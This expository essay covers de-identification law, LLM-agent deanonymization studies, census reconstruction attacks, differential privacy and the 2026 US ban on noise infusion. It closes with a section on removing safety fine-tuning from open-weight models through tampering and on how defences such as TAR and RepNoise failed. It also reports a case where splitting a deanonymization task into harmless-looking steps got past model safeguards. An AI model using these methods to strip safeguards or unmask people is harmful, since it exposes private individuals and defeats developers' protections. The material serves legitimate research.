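American and European law both accept some risk that someone will identify a person in anonymized data. The US rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) allows two methods of de-identification. Under Safe Harbor, the publisher removes 18 listed kinds of identifier. Under expert determination, a specialist judges that the remaining risk is very small. The US health department declined to require zero risk because that would have prevented many valuable uses of the data.

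Safe Harbor makes the attack on Weld much harder. It limits the date of birth to the year and usually limits the ZIP code to its first three digits. Barth-Jones calculates that Weld would have shared those details with 7,299 other men. In a 2011 test for the health department, a team tried to match about 15,000 Safe Harbor records with an expensive commercial database, and the hospital system checked the results. Two matches were right, a rate of 0.013%.

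Those records were tables, but doctors also write notes. Deleting a ZIP code from a note leaves other details that can hint at where the patient lives. Someone who rides in dressage competitions, for example, probably does not live in a poor neighbourhood. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, measured how much such clues reveal, using 222,949 notes from a New York hospital. They removed the identifiers with a standard tool and trained a small language model to guess six facts about each patient, including sex, borough and type of insurance. They then searched a database for patients who matched the guesses and picked one at random.

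At best, this found the right patient 0.34% of the time. The baseline, which used the most common value of each fact instead of the model's guesses, succeeded 0.0091% of the time, so the notes made the attacker about 37 times as likely to succeed. The test gave the attacker a complete list of the hospital's patients, which few outsiders would have, but the attacker didn't use social media or local gossip to choose among the remaining candidates.

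Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data count as anonymous if nobody could identify a person by "means reasonably likely to be used", given cost, time and current technology. This comes closer to a full claim about irreversibility than Safe Harbor's list does, because it takes account of what an attacker could do. But it doesn't specify the attacker's resources. *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* (Ochs and Habernal, 2026) contrasts this test with cryptography, where designers allow for the resources that attackers will have in future. The paper also describes a legal analysis of a very strict reading, under which text is anonymous only if nobody can link it even to the original. A court that must keep its original files could then publish only text so heavily edited that it would be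 useless.

Under the "reasonably likely" test, anonymous data can become personal again when an attack gets easier, even if the data hasn't changed. Releasing only totals avoids this kind of linkage, but researchers have rebuilt individual records from totals too.

### An investigator for a few dollars

Until recently, identifying someone from ordinary prose took a person with time and patience, as it did with Thelma Arnold. In December 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals, after removing some identifying details. The interviewer had asked each of the 125 scientists in the group to describe a recent research project.

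Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to pick out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. A second model then searched the web for publications that fitted each description and rated its confidence in each candidate. Li checked the seven matches with the highest ratings by hand and accepted six. Some led to a thesis, which has only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The models' safeguards against identifying people did not prevent this, because Li had split the work into steps that each looked harmless.

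Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to let it release their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By this account, it had never claimed that the transcripts were anonymous. However, the interview script for another group of participants had promised that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. The risk will also grow after the release, because Li's seventh case was probably a paper still under review, and publishing it would give an attacker something to match.

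Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested the idea on many more people. They needed accounts whose owners they already knew, so they collected the accounts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each user's posts, removing the user's name, usernames, personal web addresses and other direct identifiers but leaving in employers, universities, interests and the names of colleagues. The team then gave each summary to an AI agent, a model that chooses and carries out its own web searches, and asked it to identify the person.

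The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name in almost all the remaining cases, so its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. The same agent identified 13 of 25 academics on the discussion site Reddit at 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice there. Many of the career posts discussed software work in general terms and mentioned no employer or project. The agent also identified nine of 33 scientists in Anthropic's interviews, although the researchers had to judge those matches themselves.

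In a separate experiment, researchers worked in the other direction, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A model summarized every account, and a search program picked the 100 accounts most similar to each profile. One model then chose the most likely account, and a stronger one checked the choice and gave a confidence level. An attacker can raise precision by ignoring less confident answers, but this lowers recall, the share of people correctly found.

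| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Matching in the style of the Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by similarity of summaries | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then checking by language models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The rise from 0.1% to 45.1% exaggerates the advance in one respect, because Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their method for tables of ratings and the team had to adapt it to a list of 332 attributes such as cities and programming languages. A closer comparison used film discussions on Reddit. At 99% precision, the new method found only 2.8% of people, and the old one found none. Users who discussed more films were much easier to find. At 90% precision, the new method found 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

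Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are biased. People who link to their LinkedIn pages have not tried to hide, and the researchers write that the edited profiles are "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts". They expect recall to be lower for other people, but argue that a careful attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses. Even if that is true, precision would fall. If the agent made the same 25 mistakes among 338 more cautious users but correctly identified only 50, a third of its answers would be wrong.

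Precision also falls when many of the people an attacker looks for are not on the list at all. Let $\pi$ be the share of targets who are on it. Of those, the attacker finds a share $r$ and confuses a share $w$ with someone else. Of the targets who are not on the list, the attacker wrongly names a share $f$. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + \pi w + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The team reports that on Reddit, a version of its attack kept 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 was on the list. That requires the attack to falsely match no more than about one in a million targets who are not on the list. The team tested about 5,000 such targets, far too few to measure a rate that low. If the true rate were one in 10,000, precision would be about 8%. So the claim that the attack works when matches are extremely rare is much less secure than the main results.

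As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, the models didn't need to notice anything a good investigator would miss. The clues were already in the posts, and the models made using them far less work. A pseudonym used to protect most people because nobody would spend hours identifying them. That protection depended on the attacker's budget, so it weakened for every old post at once, including those by people who had stopped writing years before.

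### Whether the models already knew the answers

A language model may also identify someone because it has read the original. Ochs and Habernal argue that this makes many published attacks on text with names removed look stronger than they are. In one attack, GPT-3 recognized 59% of celebrities from biographies without names, but it had been trained on Wikipedia, which has pages about those celebrities. In another, GPT-4 named people in five of seven anonymized Swiss court rulings after the researchers supplied news articles containing the names.

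The clearest example is a 2023 experiment with GPT-2, a small early language model. Researchers trained the model on the original documents, including cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and then had it fill in names that they had removed. It got up to 18% of the names in the court cases right. A second model, trained on the edited documents, got none right, which suggests that the first model had memorized the names.

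Ochs and Habernal ran a small test on texts their model was unlikely to have read. They used transcripts of 41 little-watched travel videos, all uploaded after the model's release, and 28 Czech court notices that had been online only briefly under public links. With three guesses for each gap, the model restored 19% of the removed items in the transcripts and 5.5% in the notices. Many of the restored items were places, such as New York in a video that still mentioned the "I Love NY gift shop". The personal names it restored in the transcripts were mostly famous ones, such as Buddha, and it never recovered the name of a video's maker. In one Czech notice, the editing tool had removed a name twice but missed it the third time.

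The researchers do not conclude that removing names is safe. They think attacks may well work, but that outside researchers cannot show this properly without private documents, which they rarely get. The ethics board at their own university refused to let them use leaked data.

This criticism does not apply to the Weld, AOL, Netflix, taxi or phone cases, because none of them involved a language model. It barely applies to Jiang and colleagues' study, which used private hospital notes and a model trained only on general text. Li's results also mostly hold up. The matched papers were public, but the transcripts were new, and a match revealed who had made the remarks about using AI, a link nobody had published. However, no participant confirmed a match, which weakens Li's evidence.

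The Hacker News results are the most open to the objection that the models had already seen the answers. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models have trained on Hacker News and Reddit, though not on LinkedIn profiles. A model might therefore have read the page where a user linked to a LinkedIn profile. The unedited pages were also on the public web, which the agent in the first experiment could search. The researchers counter that the models did better when they reasoned for longer, which memory alone would not explain. In the LinkedIn experiment, longer reasoning raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%, but it made almost no difference at 90% precision, where recall was 55.0% with short reasoning and 54.2% with long.

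Lermen and colleagues also reply that memorization would not make the threat any smaller, since a real attacker could use the same models. That is right for someone who posts on a public forum, but not for a hospital deciding whether to share notes that have never been online, because no model can have memorized them. The hospital cannot use the 67% from Hacker News as an estimate of its own risk, and Jiang and colleagues' 0.34% is a better starting point.

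## Rebuilding individual records from published totals

Every published total limits what the individual records behind it can be. Enough totals about the same people can leave only one possible set of records, and an attacker who works it out can then match those records with names. For about half a century, statistical agencies treated totals as safer than individual records because totals contain no rows for an attacker to match with names.

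### A block with three residents

Suppose an office publishes that three people live on a block, with a mean age of 36 and a median age of 30. Their ages add up to 108 and the middle one is 30, so the youngest and oldest ages add up to 78. The youngest could be any age from 0 to 30, which leaves 31 possible sets of ages.

A second table shows that two of the residents are female and that their mean age is 19, so their ages add up to 38. Neither can be the oldest resident, who is at least 48, so the females must be the younger two, aged 8 and 30. The youngest and oldest residents' ages add up to 78, so the third resident is a man of 70. If another table counts one male resident on disability benefit, his neighbours learn that he receives it, though he told only the census taker.

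Rounding would help. If the office rounded both means to the nearest ten, 600 combinations of ages would fit the two tables. But each further table about the same block would rule some of them out.

### Approximate answers to many questions

Small errors in the totals may not prevent this either, as Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003). Their database holds one secret about each of $n$ people, such as whether the person has a disease, written as $d_i = 1$ for yes and $d_i = 0$ for no. An attacker picks a group $q$ and asks how many people in it have the disease. The database's owner gives an answer $a_q$ that is wrong by at most $E$:

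$$\left|a_q - \sum_{i \in q} d_i\right| \le E.$$

If the owner publishes an answer for every possible group, the attacker can search for any list of ones and zeros that fits all the answers to within $E$. Such a list can be wrong about at most $4E$ people. If it marks $m$ ill people as healthy, the true total for that group is $m$ and the list's total is 0. The published answer is within $E$ of both, so $m$ is at most $2E$. By the same argument, at most $2E$ healthy people are marked as ill. With 10,000 people and $E = 100$, the attacker would be right about at least 96% of them.

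Nobody can ask about every group, because there are $2^n$. Dinur and Nissim's second result needs far fewer questions but requires smaller errors. When $E$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, an attacker who asks about roughly $n (\log n)^2$ randomly chosen groups can recover nearly the whole database in a practical amount of computing time. For 10,000 people, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100, and a random group contains about 5,000 people. Errors of a few people in each answer would therefore give little protection against someone who could ask enough questions. But the theorem describes what happens as databases grow, so it doesn't give an exact threshold for any particular database.

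It also lets the attacker choose the groups, whereas a census office chooses its own tables. Only a test can show whether those tables reveal enough to rebuild individual records.

### The attack on the 2010 census

The 2010 US Census counted 308,745,538 people, and the Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about them, nearly 500 per person. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried to rebuild the individual records from a small part of these statistics. The authors were not neutral, because John Abowd had been the Bureau's chief scientist and had led its move to the method that the paper defends. But the reconstruction uses only published tables and the team released its programs, so the public can check it.

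The Bureau had applied much stricter rules to individual records than to tables. It released the records only as a 10% sample, and gave no location more specific than an area of at least 100,000 people. Its tables covered areas as small as a census block. Inhabited blocks averaged about 50 residents, and some had only one. To protect the tables, the Bureau relied mainly on swapping, which meant exchanging the locations of some households before computing the totals.

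The team used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, covering five variables: block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They wrote every published number as an equation about the unknown records and used a commercial optimization program to find records that satisfied all the equations. Some blocks could be solved without the program. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, and three tables together showed that this person was a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29.

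A set of records that fits the published tables may still be wrong, like the sharp portraits that PULSE invented from blurred faces. So the researchers also had the program calculate how much any two solutions could differ. In 70% of the inhabited blocks, only one solution was possible when age was sorted into 38 bands (single years up to 21 and wider bands after that). That solution must be the set of records the Bureau had used to make the tables, and an attacker can confirm this without seeing any confidential data.

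Those blocks contained 97 million people, only 31% of the population, because the blocks with only one solution were mostly small. In an earlier run without two of the race tables, 65% of blocks had only one solution, and they contained 83 million people. Adding the two tables, which gave exact counts of the kind a census office routinely publishes, exposed another 14.3 million records.

The certainty applies to the records after swapping. To find out how often an attacker would learn someone's real answers, Abowd and colleagues matched the rebuilt records with two lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. One list came from commercial databases from about 2010, and only 37% of its usable entries agreed with the census on the person, block, sex and age band. The other came from the census itself, with race and ethnicity removed, to imitate an attacker with excellent information. They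 then filled in each person's race and ethnicity from the matching rebuilt record and compared the result with the original census form.

The researchers were most concerned about people who were the only ones of their sex and age band on their block and whose combination of race and ethnicity was not the most common one there. In the perfectly rebuilt blocks, the attack correctly inferred race and ethnicity for 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. The lowest accuracy the paper gives for people who differed from their neighbours in this way is 60.3%.

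### What guessing would have achieved

Critics have argued that much of this success was possible without an attack. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper examined an earlier version of the Bureau's results, which counted how many rebuilt records matched real ones. They compared the Bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. In their simulation, chance alone produced most of the matches.

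A rough calculation shows how invented records can match real people by chance. Suppose a block has 100 residents, each equally likely to have any of 150 combinations of sex and age. An invented record with a random sex and age then has a 49% chance of matching at least one resident. Abowd and colleagues object that Ruggles and Van Riper let several invented records match the same person. If each resident can match only one record, the expected share of records that match falls to 39%, so the correction matters, but many records still match by chance.

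Krishnamurty Muralidhar objected in 2022 that a vast number of different reconstructions could fit the same tables and attach different identities to the records. He argued that the Bureau could not claim to have re-identified anyone unless it proved that the solution was unique. The calculation of how much two solutions can differ is a good answer to this objection and to much of the argument about chance. For 97 million people there is only one solution, however many matches a random guess would produce. The objection still has some force for the other 212 million, although the team showed that no more than 20.1% of records nationwide could differ from the Bureau's file on the banded version of the variables.

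Paul Francis raised a harder problem in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022). Francis guessed that everyone on a block had its most common race and ethnicity. This method needed only a person's address, made a guess for 98% of people, and was right for about 75%. The tables came from the 2020 census, which already had the Bureau's new protection. Francis did not conclude that the tables were unsafe. A census is supposed to let people learn that a neighbourhood is mostly Hispanic, and a correct guess about a resident does not show that anyone's census form has leaked.

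Ruggles extended the criticism in 2024, arguing that the Bureau had damaged its statistics to guard against a threat it had never convincingly demonstrated.

The dispute is therefore about which baseline to use. Abowd and colleagues propose comparing what an attacker infers with what the same attacker could have inferred from tables that left out the person's own answers. For someone who resembles the neighbours, the two are nearly the same, because the neighbours' answers support the same guess. But if the person differs from everyone else on the block, tables without that person's form would contain no trace of the unusual answer, and a guess based on the majority would always be wrong. The attack's 95% should therefore be compared with 0%.

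This is the right comparison for judging whether a person's answers leaked, but its baseline of zero is a little too low for a real attacker. The baseline is zero because the study selected people whom the majority guess gets wrong. An attacker who has their names could often do better by looking at surnames, though probably not by enough to close a gap of 95 points. The study shows a serious leak for 3.4 million people, about 1% of the population. The critics are right that, for most of the 97 million, an outsider learned little about race from the attack beyond what the block's majority would have suggested, so it is a misreading to quote the larger number as a count of people harmed.

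Neighbours often know a person's race and ethnicity too. Abowd and colleagues reply that the same approach could expose a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or a household with more people than its lease allows. That seems plausible because the Bureau also published household tables, but the team did not rebuild household records.

### Noise with a proof

The comparison with and without one person's answers is also the idea behind differential privacy, which Nissim and three colleagues defined in 2006. It is a condition on the method that turns confidential data into published results. Let $M$ be that method, which includes some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be any two datasets that differ in one person's record. The method satisfies differential privacy if, for every set $R$ of possible results,

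$$P(M(D) \in R) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in R).$$

This means that the office would have been nearly as likely to publish any given result if that person had answered differently. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how far apart the two probabilities can be. At zero, they are equal. This meets Shannon's condition for perfect secrecy, but the results are useless because they do not depend on anyone's answers.

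For a simple count, one person's answer can change the true total by at most 1. The office can satisfy the formula by adding a random number, positive or negative, drawn from a Laplace distribution and with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$. The table shows the effect on an attacker who already knows everyone else's answer and thinks the last person is equally likely to have said yes or no.

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in the attacker's odds | Greatest certainty the attacker can reach | Average error in the count |
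|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 1 |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 99.995% | 0.1 |

An error of 10 barely matters in a city's population but makes the count for a three-person block useless. The epsilons of separate releases add up, so ten counts of the same people with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each have a combined limit of 1. An office can set a total in advance and stop publishing when it reaches that total, which limits how much individually harmless answers can reveal together.

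The proof holds whatever outside information an attacker has, so the publisher does not have to predict what outsiders know, as they would with k-anonymity. It also covers attackers with unlimited computing power and attacks nobody has invented yet, because no processing of the published numbers can add information about the original answers.

But a large epsilon makes the guarantee weak. For the data on people in the 2020 census tables used to redraw voting districts, the Bureau set $\varepsilon$ at 17.14, under a slightly looser version of the definition. At that value $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 28 million, so the formula alone would allow an attacker to become practically certain of someone's answer. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau chose its settings to keep the data as useful as possible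 at an acceptable level of privacy, not to provide a rock-solid guarantee.

The case for the 2020 tables therefore depends largely on tests. Abowd and colleagues report that the new system withstood their reconstruction attacks. The alternatives they tried, withholding more figures and swapping more households, either left people exposed or damaged the data too much for drawing districts. This evidence is useful but covers only the attacks they ran, while a proof with a small epsilon would cover every attack.

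Faulty code can also break the guarantee. The mathematics assumes perfectly precise numbers, but computers round them. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that, with the usual way of generating the noise, this rounding could give away the true value, because it makes some results possible from one original number and impossible from another.

Differential privacy also does not hide facts about a population. A study that links smoking to lung cancer lets an insurer draw conclusions about every smoker, including those who took no part in the study. Francis's guesses from the 2020 tables are conclusions of this kind, and a census that prevented them would be of little use.

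### The ban on added noise

On 4 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned "noise infusion", the addition of random values to data, in any statistical product. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), applies to the Bureau and to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the country's economic accounts. The agencies must first try "coarsening", which covers rounding, grouping and publishing ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can no longer use its 2010 method or its 2020 one.

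Under the order, the department's primary objective is accurate and objective information. A department spokesperson said "indiscriminate" use of noise had undermined confidence in its statistics, but did not respond when NPR asked for examples, according to Connecticut Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Brookings' *What's the noise?* notes that supporters also regard grouping and rounding as more transparent and easier to understand.

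One reasonable complaint is that a published range of 20 to 29 is vague but true, while a figure of 24 with added noise may be false. Desfontaines agrees that the 2020 figures were less accurate than those of 2010, and that researchers could no longer ignore the errors. Swapping had added noise to the census for decades, but users had found that noise easier to overlook.

It is doubtful that the order will make the figures more accurate. Rounding a count to the nearest ten changes it by 2.5 on average, while noise with $\varepsilon = 1$ changes it by 1 on average, though occasionally by much more. The Association of Public Data Users says in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that newer methods are often more accurate than rounding. It expects the order to result in less privacy, less usable data or both, especially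 in rural areas. In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and the Bureau may have to merge or withhold many of their figures. Abowd told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find coarsened block data unusable. The order does not affect the state totals that determine seats in Congress, because the Bureau added no noise to those in 2020.

Coarsening can also fail to protect anyone. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a statement that many other researchers signed, describes a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend. Each has one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid revealing how many people any one business employs, the Bureau publishes a total for each town and a county total for each industry. Those four totals do not settle the individual numbers. But North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottling company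 are publicly owned, and a fifth total for publicly owned businesses would settle all of them. If brewing employs 32 people, publicly owned businesses 20 and South Bend's two businesses 28, then North Bend's brewery employs

$$\frac{32 + 20 - 28}{2} = 12.$$

Each total covers two businesses, so checking one table at a time would not reveal the problem. The Bureau could prevent the leak by dropping a total or rounding heavily, but it would have to search everything it publishes for combinations of totals that expose a single business. The order does not remove the Bureau's legal duty of confidentiality.

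Dwork considers the order political and points to an explanation of the 2020 method published by the Center for Renewing America, which White House budget director Russell Vought founded. The center complains that even with a citizenship question on the census, differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals". The confidentiality law requires preventing people from learning an individual's answers. The order's text does not mention citizenship, and the center's complaint does not show why the department issued it.

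So far the effects look smaller than the critics feared. Hart (2026) reported in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that Bureau leaders said in August they were not discontinuing any products. The first results of the American Community Survey under the new rules came out on 29 October, more than six weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of tables with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence of lost detail.

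Those tables mostly cover places with at least 65,000 residents, where coarsening reduces the data's usefulness least. If a table has as much detail as before, the Bureau may have found a good substitute for noise, or people may now have less protection. Readers can't tell which from the table alone. The survey's five-year estimates, which cover much smaller places, will be a harder test. The Census Bureau (2026) said on 4 December that it was working towards releasing them in January 2027. It plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

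The order does not affect tables that are already public, so the 2020 census keeps its noise and whatever guarantee came with it. But the proof applies only while the Bureau uses the method. People who fill in a 2030 form would not be protected if the Bureau published the results without noise, and people in the 2020 census would lose their protection if it published exact versions of the same tables, because an attacker could use those instead. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by the presidential adviser Stephen Miller, sued over the use of differential privacy to force the release of new 2020 results. A court ruled that the group had sued too late, and according to Connecticut Public, the case it has since refiled challenges a different statistical technique.

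## Why safety fine-tuning can be removed

Unlike differential privacy, safety fine-tuning comes with no provable guarantee. It teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but leaves most of what the model learned in pretraining in place, so it is more like a black rectangle drawn over text that is still in the file. Anyone who can train the model further can change its behaviour again. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, but none that outsiders have tested thoroughly has withstood a determined attacker.

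### What the training changes

A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives. If someone asks it how to make a poison, it may well answer, because some of the text it learned from did. For safety fine-tuning, the developer collects requests of this kind, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model to make the refusals more probable. In the simplest version, the training program reduces the quantity

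$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(\text{refusal}_i \mid \text{request}_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. In other versions, people or a second model compare pairs of answers, and the program trains the model towards the better one.

The formula does not measure what the model knows. A refusal with a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the total, which leaves the program a lot to correct, but a refusal at 99% adds only 0.01. So training has little further effect once the model refuses reliably, whether or not it could still answer. According to Casper and colleagues, knowledge is also hard to remove or substantially change once a model has learned it.

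The best evidence that models keep harmful knowledge after safety fine-tuning comes from further training on harmless data. In 2023 a team led by Xiangyu Qi reported that a little further training made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the examples were harmless and the user wasn't trying to remove the safeguards. Harmless examples don't teach a model how to make a poison, so a model that gives correct instructions after training on them must have had the knowledge already.

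The comparison with a black rectangle is loose, though. Someone can delete the rectangle without changing the text beneath it, but a model's refusals and knowledge depend on the same weights. To remove the refusals, an attacker has to alter the model, which takes some computing and can damage it. The altered model answers more requests, but it may differ a good deal from the model before safety fine-tuning. It also composes a new answer each time and may get it wrong, whereas the text under a rectangle is fixed.

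### Twenty-one models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily nine kinds of tampering removed refusals from 21 open-weight models. Two kinds trained the model on harmless data, to imitate users who mean no harm, and one changed the model's internal signals while it ran, without changing its weights. For each model and kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result. An automated grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

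Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no special defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. Harmless training still weakened refusals, as it had in 2023, though much less than harmful training did. Meta's widely used Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after malicious tampering.

The team counted a result only if the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning had fallen by no more than a tenth. Without this rule, the search sometimes picked models that looked very harmful but had lost most of their ability, including one whose general score dropped from 59% to 18%. The rule makes the results more believable, but the grader could still reward a convincing but wrong answer.

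Most of the models were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. In preliminary tests, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were about as easy to tamper with. The study did not cover the biggest open-weight models, but nothing in its results suggests that size protects a model.

### Training against simulated attacks

One way to make a safeguard last is to train the model against simulated attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method of this kind called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard. A program then runs a short burst of harmful training on the model, measures how much of the safeguard survives, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. It repeats this hundreds of times. In symbols, it looks for the weights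 $\theta$ that minimize

$$\lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{ability}}(\theta).$$

The first term measures how badly the safeguard performs on average after a simulated attack. The second measures the harm to the model's ordinary abilities, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between the terms.

The TAR paper's abstract claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", where a step is one adjustment of the weights. The team tested 28 attacks, some of them 5,000 steps long. Most of this work was on a version of TAR meant to stop a model from answering questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. After the attacks, the protected model answered about a third of the biological questions correctly on average, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model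 and 25% for guessing.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals, even in its developers' own tests. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary safety fine-tuning.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the attacks on the weapons-related version, using the published model and the developers' own code. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The published results fell within the range they found, but in the most successful run of each attack, the score on biological questions rose above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

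A single run is a poor test because an attacker can try again. If an attack works with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

An attack that fails 70% of the time will usually look harmless to a researcher who runs it once. An attacker who tries it five times will succeed at least once 83% of the time, and can start each attempt from a fresh copy of the model.

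Other small changes to the test mattered. The attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues used a standard training program instead of the developers' own, or slightly altered the training schedule. With an earlier version of the TAR model, they didn't need to train at all. When they put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it got more than 45% right, up from about 25% on the standard test. The developers' next version no longer had this weakness, but it responded poorly to harmless biology questions.

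Qi and colleagues also examined why TAR had resisted some attacks. Further training tended to become unstable in its first few steps, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Attacks that stayed stable through those steps usually worked. If this explanation is right, much of TAR's apparent strength came from a side effect that an attacker could avoid.

Qi and colleagues had similar results with RepNoise, a 2024 defence that trains a model so that its internal signals for harmful material resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The developers' test used the examples in the same order every time. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the worst of five runs often left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. Training on a small set of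 entirely harmless examples also largely restored its harmful answers.

### Why the first tests were too favourable

The developers of these defences chose which attacks to test, and those attacks were less varied than their number suggests. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 attacks in TAR's biological tests used the same method and data with different settings. Only two used a cheaper and very common form of fine-tuning, and both teams found that it defeated the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues did report this weakness, but their main result was an average over all the attacks, which two successful ones barely change. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% accuracy and two restore it to 65%, the average is 28%, even though an attacker would need only one of those two.

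Tamirisa and colleagues also added some attacks to the test after those attacks broke earlier versions of the method. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but it means the developers had adapted the final version to part of its own test. Its score is therefore weaker evidence of how well it would resist attacks that nobody had tried.

Machine-learning security researchers have made this mistake before. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) traces it to at least 2018, when three researchers showed that a family of defences against inputs altered to fool a model seemed strong only because the tests were faulty. As *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) notes, a claim that a defence withstands every attack in its evaluation is fragile, because someone may break the defence later. The Australian tests of Acrobat's redaction tool had the same weakness.

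Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims and compare them to the ratings on safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so buyers know roughly what it won't withstand. A claim that a defence survives 5,000 training steps is a poor guide to the time and money needed to undo it, though it looks as precise as a safe rating. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It is less clear how hard it would be for an attacker to get suitable training data.

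### Damaging or slowing the attacker's model

Some researchers accept that an attacker will train the model and try to make the result useless. In 2025 Chen and colleagues presented Self-Degraded Defense (SDD), which is meant to make malicious fine-tuning also ruin the model's general abilities, so that the attacker gets a model that will answer anything, but badly. When Hossain and colleagues added SDD to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and to a Chinese model of similar size, average harmfulness after malicious tampering stayed within 0.04 of the level for the undefended models. They had excluded results in which the model lost more than a tenth of its general score, so the attacks measured here had left the models' general abilities largely intact.

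Another idea is to make the model learn so slowly that further training is impractical. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked out how far this can go. Rosati had earlier led the work on RepNoise.

The more sharply a model's error curves as its weights change, the smaller the training steps must be, because large ones overshoot and wreck the model. Let $L$ be the greatest curvature, $d$ the distance from the current weights to the ones the attacker wants, and $\epsilon$ the error the attacker will tolerate. Under favourable conditions, the best standard method is guaranteed to get there in about

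$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{2L}{\epsilon}}$$

steps. If a developer makes $L$ 10,000 times as large, this number becomes 100 times as large.

Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, raises the curvature by multiplying certain quantities inside the model by a large factor and cancelling the effect elsewhere. The model's answers stay practically the same, and its scores on general tests moved by about a point at most. With a large enough factor, ordinary further training wrecked the model before it could learn anything harmful. When Rosati and colleagues varied one ordinary training setting, none of the earlier defences they compared passed the same tests. At one setting, a model protected by TAR was back to 60% on the biological questions after an average of 66 steps, rather than thousands. The undefended model took about 10, so TAR did slow the attack, though the undefended model had a head start because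 it began at 48% and the TAR model at 29%.

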